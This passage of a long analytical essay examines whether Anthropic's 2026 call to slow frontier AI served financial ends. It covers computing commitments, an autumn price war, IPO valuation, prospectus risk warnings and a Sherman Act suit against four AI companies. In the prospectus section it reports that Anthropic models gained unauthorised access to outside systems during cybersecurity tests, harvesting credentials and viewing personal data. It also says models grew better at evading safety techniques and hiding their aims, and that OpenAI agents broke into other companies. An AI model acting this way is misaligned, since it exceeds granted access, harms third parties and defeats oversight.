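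These commitments weaken the savings argument because a company must pay for the chips it has agreed to rent whether or not it trains on them. If contracts cover 15 of the 20 that the company in the invented example hoped to save, it saves only 5, still makes a loss of 5, and loses the same revenue next year.

Anthropic could try to renegotiate its contracts or let other companies use its chips. But if every frontier company slowed down at once, they would all need less computing power for training, so few would want to take over someone else's contract.

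The short-term computing is easier to cut. By a rough calculation from MarketWatch's and EconoTimes' figures, Anthropic spent at least $8.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the $5.0 billion of short-term computing was at most 60% of that spending. Anthropic would have avoided an operating loss for the quarter if it had used 11% less short-term computing without losing any sales.

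*Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook research note, describes Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could stop paying fairly quickly. But if it had given notice on the day of Amodei's essay, the contract would have run until 11 December, more than three weeks after the company's shares started trading.

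The savings argument has a timing problem in Anthropic's case, because any saving from delaying the training of its next model came too late to improve the accounts in the prospectus. The last quarterly accounts that investors saw before the listing covered the period to 30 September, 18 days after the essay. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, after it had sold the shares.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives investors little reason to have paid more in the expectation of later savings. Anthropic promised to let external evaluators in, but treated pacing as something the whole industry had to do together. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to limit. An investor who believed this would expect Anthropic to keep spending heavily on research.

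A better version of the savings argument works even if Anthropic keeps all its contracts. Developers can use many of the same chips for training and for serving customers, so if Anthropic trained less, it could move chips to paying customers and rent less expensive short-term computing. According to Lee Goo-soon's column, published three days before the essay, investors were reportedly asking Anthropic for its revenue per gigawatt of computing power. Moving chips from research to customers would raise that figure even if total spending stayed the same.

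This would work only while customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply. The company intends to replace short-term computing with its own long-term capacity, which would lower its costs per chip without any slowdown but commit more of its spending years in advance.

Anthropic kept adding to its commitments after the call. Rijo notes that its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. A company that expected to need much less computing would have had little reason to commit more, though Anthropic may have wanted the extra capacity mainly for customers.

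Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates from the October prospectus that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. The company can easily pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but it could struggle if demand is close to saturation. Its commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue, published after Williams's analysis, was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

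MarketWatch reports that Rolfes estimated Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up. The $447.5 billion due by then is well below $600 billion. The additional payments that EconoTimes mentions would bring the total to about $600 billion if they all fell due before 2031 too.

Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic could afford commitments of about $900 billion because it would pay them over many years, from its cash and each year's earnings. He also promised to pace the development and release of AI until the company was confident that the technology was safe and under human control, Jung Seung-pil reported on iNews24. Anthropic can do both if its revenue grows quickly while its models improve more slowly. If revenue depends on better models, a long slowdown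 would make the payments much harder to afford.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI therefore lost $160 for every $100 of revenue. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

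The savings argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's loss was much larger, so it had more reason to look for savings. It also has more time to make them before going public. In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI's IPO in 2027, so lower training costs in late 2026 and early 2027 could still appear in the accounts that its investors see.

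OpenAI would have had to cut its 2025 costs by more than 60% to break even on the same revenue. A modest slowdown would save far less. Higher revenue could help much more, as it did at Anthropic in the spring. The 2025 accounts are also nearly a year old, and a company's finances can change completely in that time. Anthropic took in more revenue in the first three months of 2026 than the $4.6 billion it took in during all of 2025.

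### The price war of autumn 2026

OpenAI began winning back customers after it released GPT-5.6 in July. Customers of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, then spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Song Kyung-jae (2026) reports this, citing the *Financial Times*, in *'가격 전쟁' 앤스로픽, 상장 뒤 성장 신화 무너지나* ("'Price war': will Anthropic's growth myth collapse after it lists?"), a *Financial News* article of 20 September.

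Eric Glyman, a co-founder of the payments company Ramp, said AI companies were in their first real price competition. Ramp had cut its AI spending by 40% by using cheaper models for simple work, which Glyman said doesn't require the most expensive ones.

OpenAI then offered business customers discounts of 20% to 30% off its list prices, and larger ones to some. It also discounted Codex, its coding tool, or gave it away. Kim Seon-min (2026) reported this in *최대 40% 할인 제안* ("Offering discounts of up to 40%") on Newsway, citing the technology publication *The Information*. In May, engineers at the software company Rippling had used Anthropic's products for 57% of their AI coding work and OpenAI's for 16%. By October, Rippling was among the companies moving towards OpenAI to save money.

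Anthropic's accounts already reflected some of this pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is slightly more than its operating loss. Higher usage may have offset part of the cuts, since customers tend to use more of a product when it is cheaper.

Open-weight models add to the pressure even where few customers use them. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares the price of a million output tokens, which is $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A customer can threaten to switch even if the cheaper model is somewhat worse. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) also argues that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies make money,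 argues that selling access to models is an unusually difficult business to sustain because the models are largely undifferentiated.

A company in this position might well want AI development to slow down. A single new model from OpenAI shifted a large share of spending on OpenRouter within weeks. If new models arrived less often, Anthropic would have to win back its customers less often, and each model would have longer to pay for itself.

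Slower progress could also make the price war worse. Amodei said on the day of the listing that AI companies, unlike most businesses, compete on quality, and that he expected the most advanced models to keep most of the market's value. If he is right, Anthropic needs to keep releasing better models to justify its prices.

Discounts can easily cost more than a slowdown saves. In the invented example, a 25% discount for every customer would reduce revenue from 100 to 75 and increase the loss from 10 to 35. Cutting training spending by 20 would still leave a loss of 15. Nothing in the call stops a company from offering such discounts, and OpenAI was offering them about six weeks after Altman endorsed the call.

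Song's article lists the slowdown debate, along with the end of high profit margins, among the things holding Anthropic back. The savings argument would predict the opposite effect from the debate.

### Incentives and intentions

On 17 September, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was scraping together two consecutive profitable quarters and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The prospectus later showed that only one of Anthropic's last seven quarters had been profitable, though the third quarter was also profitable excluding share-based pay and the donation charges. Amodei presumably knew more than the public about the third quarter's slower growth and rising computing costs when he published the essay.

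A critic can take this as a motive, since a company with rising costs and impatient investors has reason to want competition to cost less. But slowing growth also gives Anthropic a reason to avoid a slowdown, particularly with $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for, and the incentive to keep growing looks stronger. OpenAI has more to gain from lower spending because its losses are larger and its IPO is later, but it also needs its revenue to grow.

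Accounts also leave out the sales a company chose not to make. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, to make choices in line with its mission. Readers can't verify this from the prospectus, because the accounts would look the same if Anthropic had tried to win that revenue and failed.

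## Safety uncertainty and the stock market listings

Safety uncertainty is investors' doubt about whether accidents, lawsuits or government orders will interrupt an AI company's business. The critics' sixth claim is that the slowdown call reduced this doubt and so made shares in Anthropic and OpenAI worth more. This is probably the least damning of the seven claims, since a company that really becomes safer deserves a higher share price.

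### How a possible accident lowers the share price

If an AI company's agents broke into a hospital's computers and shut down its equipment, patients might sue, the government might order the company to withdraw the model, and customers might leave. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. After an accident, Anthropic's revenue could therefore fall much faster than the payments it owes on its computing contracts. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

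Investors who see some chance of such a loss pay less for the shares now. The discount is roughly the chance of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. It can be larger if the accident would hurt many companies at once, because owning shares in several of them then wouldn't protect investors. Anthropic expects AI accidents to be like this. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes its warning that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

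Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want careful competitors, apart from any wish to hold them back. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and Anthropic could not have stopped them by improving its own safety work. Shared standards might prevent some such accidents, and a slower pace would give every company more time to find faults before they cause harm.

The danger that worries Amodei most, that AI could kill everyone, may hardly affect Anthropic's share price. Its shares would become worthless, but so would the government bonds an investor might have bought instead. Investors have more reason to worry about accidents they would survive. A company that only wanted to reassure them could discuss those accidents without mentioning extinction.

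### A worked example

Suppose a company is worth 1,000 if it avoids a serious safety failure and 200 if it has one. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

| | Chance of failure | Value without a failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10% | 1,000 | 920 |
| Safer, with the same growth | 5% | 1,000 | 960 |
| Safer, but with slower growth | 5% | 900 | 865 |

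Halving the chance of failure raises the expected value from 920 to 960. But if the slowdown also reduces the value of the good outcome by 10%, the expected value falls to 865, and investors would have been better off with the original risk. They gain only if the slowdown reduces the value of the good outcome by less than about 4%.

The result changes if investors think the danger is greater. At a 30% chance of failure, a slowdown that halves the risk raises the expected value from 760 to 795, even after the company loses a tenth of the good outcome. The break-even point is a starting risk of about 22%. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A lesser disaster is presumably more likely. An investor who shared Amodei's fears might therefore welcome a slowdown for purely financial reasons, while one who thought them exaggerated would expect to lose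 money from it.

How much a slowdown would reduce growth depends on which companies join it. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. If Anthropic alone stopped releasing models, it could lose customers quickly. If every company slowed down, many customers would probably keep paying for the older models.

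Outside evaluators can raise a company's value without slowing it down. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, with a 5% chance of failure, and half are careless, with a 15% chance. Investors who can't tell them apart value each at 920. If evaluators identify the careful companies, investors value those at 960 and the careless ones at 880. A company that knows it is careful gains by letting evaluators in, and investors may then become suspicious of any competitor that refuses.

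This fits what happened in September. Anthropic and OpenAI both immediately promised to admit evaluators, which does little to slow their growth, and neither promised to slow down alone. Their actions are equally consistent with sincerity, because admitting evaluators was the only step a company could take by itself.

### The first filings and the June paper

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. This let the regulator review the document before the public saw it.

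| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential filing |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes the paper *When AI Builds Itself* |
| 8 June | OpenAI files confidentially |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access to both models |
| 1 July | Both models return |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
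| September | Altman says OpenAI will not list in 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading on Nasdaq |

In *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the paper's evidence was that Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024, and that the longest tasks AI could complete half the time had grown from about four minutes to about 12 hours. Favaro and Clark thought that one company pausing alone would achieve much less than a coordinated pause.

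The paper drew the same suspicion as Amodei's essay three months later. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that the paper came days after the filing and recalled an old charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition in place or slow its competitors down to gain time for itself.

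One of the Fudan researchers' two arguments is about timing. They say that a company needs a good story before an IPO and that safety distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors. But almost six months passed between Anthropic's filing and its first day of trading, and the company publishes warnings about AI so often that one was very likely to fall near some step in the process. OpenAI's timing was even closer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Altman and Pachocki issued a call the same week OpenAI filed for an IPO, asking for an international body with the power to slow frontier development.

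The better argument is that figures on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research are both evidence of danger and what a company would show investors to prove that it leads the field. The researchers add that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after the paper.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the paper a "bait and switch" because it described faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent evaluator had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the acceleration had been small, the paper would look much more like an advertisement. Part of Marcus's objection still stands, since people still supervise the work.

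The Next Web suggests a further motive, which it calls "reputational insurance". A company that has warned of a disaster can point to its warning if one happens. This would protect the company's reputation even if the warning did nothing to prevent the disaster, and the warning would cost very little.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer. According to Fudan University, Anthropic replied that Fable had much stronger safeguards than any earlier model, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability that worried the government. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions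 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

This was the kind of interruption that investors fear, and Anthropic's call for caution eight days earlier had not prevented it. Caution had already got Anthropic into trouble once, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and said the resulting restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

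Clear rules might do more for investors than a reputation for caution. If a law had specified in advance which tests a model must pass, Anthropic could have run them before the release. But the regulator that Amodei proposed that same week could also block or reverse a release. A permanent regulator would replace the risk of sudden orders, but it would reduce safety uncertainty only if investors could predict its decisions.

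The order did little visible damage. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, and by November investors valued the company far above the $965 billion valuation from its last private funding round.

### Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had estimated two days before trading began. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

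A first-day rise of 17% is roughly the long-run average for American IPOs, so it needs no special explanation and doesn't show that investors were paying for caution. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on an exchange on 12 September, so there is no market price to show how investors reacted to Amodei's essay.

Even a small effect, though, would have raised enough money to take the motive seriously. An increase of about 4%, like the one from 920 to 960 in the example, would have brought in another $3.5 billion.

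OpenAI cited safety for the opposite decision when Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026. The June *New York Times* report that Jung Seung-pil cites gives OpenAI's valuation as another reason. It was $852 billion in the company's last private round, below Anthropic's.

The two reasons may be connected. OpenAI's agents attacked two other companies in July, and investors might well pay less for its shares until they know whether it has fixed the problem. OpenAI would also have to describe the attack in a prospectus, with legal consequences if it got the description wrong. A delay would then benefit both safety and the share price.

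The two companies had also differed in tone shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes OpenAI warning customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, which was closer to its IPO, released new versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupted users less often, and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Fewer false alarms do not necessarily make a model more dangerous, but the change shows that Anthropic's customers wanted less visible caution, whatever its investors wanted.

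### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

American law gives a company good reason to describe its risks at length. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one it needed to include. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the difference between the IPO price and what the shares are worth when they sue, but the company can reduce that amount by showing that something else caused the fall in value.

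Suppose Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $40 after an accident of a kind the company knew about but had not disclosed. Buyers could claim up to $43 a share. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which implies about 980 million shares, so the claims could reach roughly $42 billion. A few lines of warning could help a company avoid such claims, so a long list of dangers in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company is unusually honest or trying to impress anyone.

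A warning can mislead if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on this ground. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the shareholders said it already knew that one had. Congress has limited lawsuits over many kinds of forecast, but those limits don't cover forecasts made in an IPO.

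Amodei's essay made this harder for Anthropic. If the prospectus had left out the danger of uncontrolled AI, any shareholder who later sued could have quoted his warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. Lawyers usually advise executives to say little in the months before an IPO, partly because the law restricts statements that could increase interest in the shares. An executive whose only concern was a smooth listing would probably have followed that advice.

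### What Anthropic told investors

Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Ortutay, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims.

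Anthropic also disclosed accidents in which four of its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

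Mills calls these the wildest risk warnings in the history of IPOs, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". Mills is comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, most of which don't mention human extinction at all, and Mowshowitz is comparing it with the more direct statements Anthropic's leaders make elsewhere. Mowshowitz also thinks that, to look like a normal company, Anthropic understated how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

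Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second document for the public. This is a fair criticism of both Anthropic and the law, since prospectus law protects only people who buy shares.

Anthropic treated pacing as a job for the whole industry. It also admitted that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities might grow faster than its safety measures. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Anthropic would lose that revenue, about $2 billion, if it caught and removed them all.

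Anthropic changed its account of AI-accelerated research twice in the three weeks after it published the prospectus. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years' normal progress in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, the kind of correction that the Facebook case encourages. It also said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo notes. On 10 November, it said in its *S-1/A-2* that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected of future models.

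Investors had nine days to consider this before trading began. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI markedly accelerating research"), Yang Liang (2026) writes of the 2 November version that such a disclosure is both a display of Anthropic's technical strength and a warning that new safety limits might delay its products. Buyers could not easily tell which mattered more. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and that it had kept its forecasts out of METR's public assessment to avoid helping competitors.

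Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it might seem. Its policy calls for closer monitoring of its own research, by people and by AI, and for more work on security and alignment. The stricter recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. This would have reassured investors who feared a sudden halt to development, but perhaps not those who feared an accident.

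Buyers also had to accept that profit would not always come first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

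Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares because this structure prevents them from voting out managers who give up revenue for safety. It also prevents them from forcing those managers to cut corners, which should reduce the chance of an accident. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to make the directors balance shareholders' interests with the company's public purpose, so the people most likely to complain that Anthropic had neglected that purpose have no right to sue.

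### Doom marketing and reassurance

Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, shows how doom marketing might work. In April 2026 the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The public heard that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell, and large companies got to use it first. Restricting the model also gave those companies time to repair the flaws, so a developer that cared only about safety might have done the same.

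Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" before he endorsed Amodei's call. He compared its approach to exaggerating a risk and then selling the solution. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reports that some experts saw Amodei's caution as partly a marketing strategy.

Doom marketing and reassuring investors are both supposed to raise the share price, but they can cancel each other out. Suppose a frightening essay persuades investors that the company in the example would be worth 1,100 instead of 1,000 if all goes well, but also doubles their estimate of the chance of failure to 20%. The expected value is still 920, so the company gains nothing. If their estimate rose above 20%, the expected value would fall.

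They also lead to different predictions about outside evaluators. A company that exaggerates its models' power should want to keep evaluators out, because they might find the models less impressive than advertised, while a company that wants to calm investors should want them in. Anthropic invited them in, and METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the public version had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The understatement is hard to explain as doom marketing and easier to explain as reassurance, although Anthropic's stated wish to hide useful information from competitors would also explain it.

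The prospectus likewise reassures more than it frightens, if Mowshowitz has read it correctly. But a company can do both by telling people that AI in general is dangerous and that its own is in good hands. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. Jung Seung-pil reports that Amodei said on the day of the listing that AI whose developers neglect safety is very different from AI whose developers concentrate on it.

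That sales pitch works best while other companies seem less careful. Amodei has asked governments to put evaluators inside every frontier company, and he said at the listing that he expected competitors to adopt safer methods. If they did, Anthropic would be less exposed to their accidents, but it would also stand out less. A company that valued its reputation for safety mainly as a brand would have reason to keep its methods to itself.

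## The charge of collusion

Customers can lose from a slowdown too. Someone who pays a fixed monthly price for Claude or ChatGPT expects the service to keep improving. If the companies agree to improve it more slowly, that person gets less for the same price. Four subscribers sued on this ground six days after Amodei published his essay, and they could win even if his essay was sincere.

### What competition law forbids

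A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers. A company that neglects its product normally loses customers to a rival, but a cartel removes that threat. Its members are always tempted to cheat, because one that quietly competes harder can take the others' customers. Successful cartels therefore need a way to check compliance. Amodei's resident evaluators could provide that check for a slowdown, whether or not they also improved safety.

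Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, dates from 1890 and forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it.

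Judges treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, a court does not ask whether the price was fair or the motive good, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Judges assess most other agreements by their overall effects, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

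An agreement to improve products slowly looks much like a limit on output, and governments have taken action against such agreements before. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of colluding since 1953 to avoid competition in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. In both cases faster progress would have made the public safer, but Amodei thinks faster progress in AI is dangerous.

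That difference may not help the AI companies much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether it would, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that defendants could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. A joint limit on the pace of AI would need almost the same defence. The limit's benefits would also go largely to people who don't buy AI subscriptions, and courts applying the rule of reason mostly count benefits to competition.

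Shared safety tests are easier to defend under antitrust law. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, since a good standard helps customers compare products. But companies can abuse standards. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited 230 people to join an American fire safety association and vote against approving plastic tubing. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the latecomer, a maker of plastic tubing, against the largest steel producer. The Korean critics' ladder charge is the same complaint about a different industry.

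### What the subscribers allege

*Buist v. Anthropic* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, as defendants. The plaintiffs filed it on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). The first plaintiff is Charles Buist, a Florida lawyer, Yoo Jin reports on AIPost. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

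They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say Amodei made the offer in his essay, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

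They also allege private contacts. Levine says that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down for safety by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to the AP report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Stan points out that the plaintiffs also do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

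The claimed harm is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and that competition would have added an improvement worth $2 a month. If an agreement delays the improvement by six months, the subscriber loses $12 of value, although the price has not changed. Ten million subscribers would together lose $120 million.

The plaintiffs want a jury to award them three times their loss, which the Clayton Act of 1914 allows, so the companies would owe $360 million in this example. They also want an injunction, a court order forbidding the agreement.

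Proving the loss will be hard. The plaintiffs concede that a deal made in September has not yet affected the products on sale, because models take months to develop, but they argue that it has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release. This is a better argument for the injunction, which the law allows against threatened harm, than for damages. Even later, proving damages would require an estimate of how good Claude would have been without the agreement. The companies could reply that a model less likely to break into a customer's computers is a better product, so more time spent on safety raises quality. They could also cite the discounts OpenAI was offering in the autumn as evidence of competition, though the alleged agreement is about pace, not price.

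OpenAI may also try to move its own subscribers' claims into private arbitration, which its consumer terms have long required for most American users. Microsoft tried this when ChatGPT users sued it, accusing it of undermining OpenAI by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge refused to send the case to arbitration but threw out the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim concerned a supplier and its customer, so its dismissal is a poor guide to how a court would treat an alleged agreement between competitors.

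By 3 October, when Levine updated the article, the plaintiffs had served all four companies with the complaint and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. No judge had approved the class or ruled on the allegations. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is on 23 December.

The subscribers' complaint is in tension with the charge that a slowdown hurts latecomers. Companies outside a cartel usually gain from it because its members have agreed to compete less hard. A private pact among the four defendants would therefore probably help Meta and Moonshot.

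### Whether the leaders agreed to anything

An agreement under Section 1 does not have to be signed or secret. The Supreme Court has described it as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Parallel conduct, in which competitors do the same thing without having agreed to, is legal. Two petrol stations on the same road can match each other's prices for years, as long as each decides for itself.

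The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter naming all of them and asking them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. The Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part. Amodei's essay, like that letter, called openly for industry-wide coordination, and the other leaders replied within hours.

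But the distributors changed their contracts, and everyone could see what they had agreed to. It is much harder to say what Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to on 12 September. The only firm promise Altman made was to admit evaluators, and none of the three named a speed, a date or a model, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to break the supposed agreement. Kwon also counts Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, among the leaders who broadly agreed with Amodei, yet the plaintiffs did not sue Microsoft.

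Courts have been wary of inferring an agreement from executives' public remarks. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted the head of one company, who had said publicly that moving into a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. It held that a case can proceed only if the plaintiffs allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

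The subscribers have more than that, chiefly Lehane's confirmation of the talks. The case depends on what the companies discussed. They probably did nothing wrong if they compared methods for testing models or told each other about security failures, but they may be in serious legal trouble if they discussed when to release models or how much computing to use in training. The complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, according to Stan, so nobody outside the companies can tell yet what they discussed. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' emails.

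SpaceXAI has the best chance of escaping the collusion charge early. Lehane did not name it among the companies in the talks, so there is little evidence against it except Musk's remark that "Dario is right".

Stan thinks the case depends above all on the sequence of statements about an antitrust waiver. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed the talks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

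The charge of collusion seems too strong. Huamani quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could refer to evaluators and safety tests at least as well as to a joint limit on speed. Treating questions about the law as evidence of guilt would also discourage companies from asking them.

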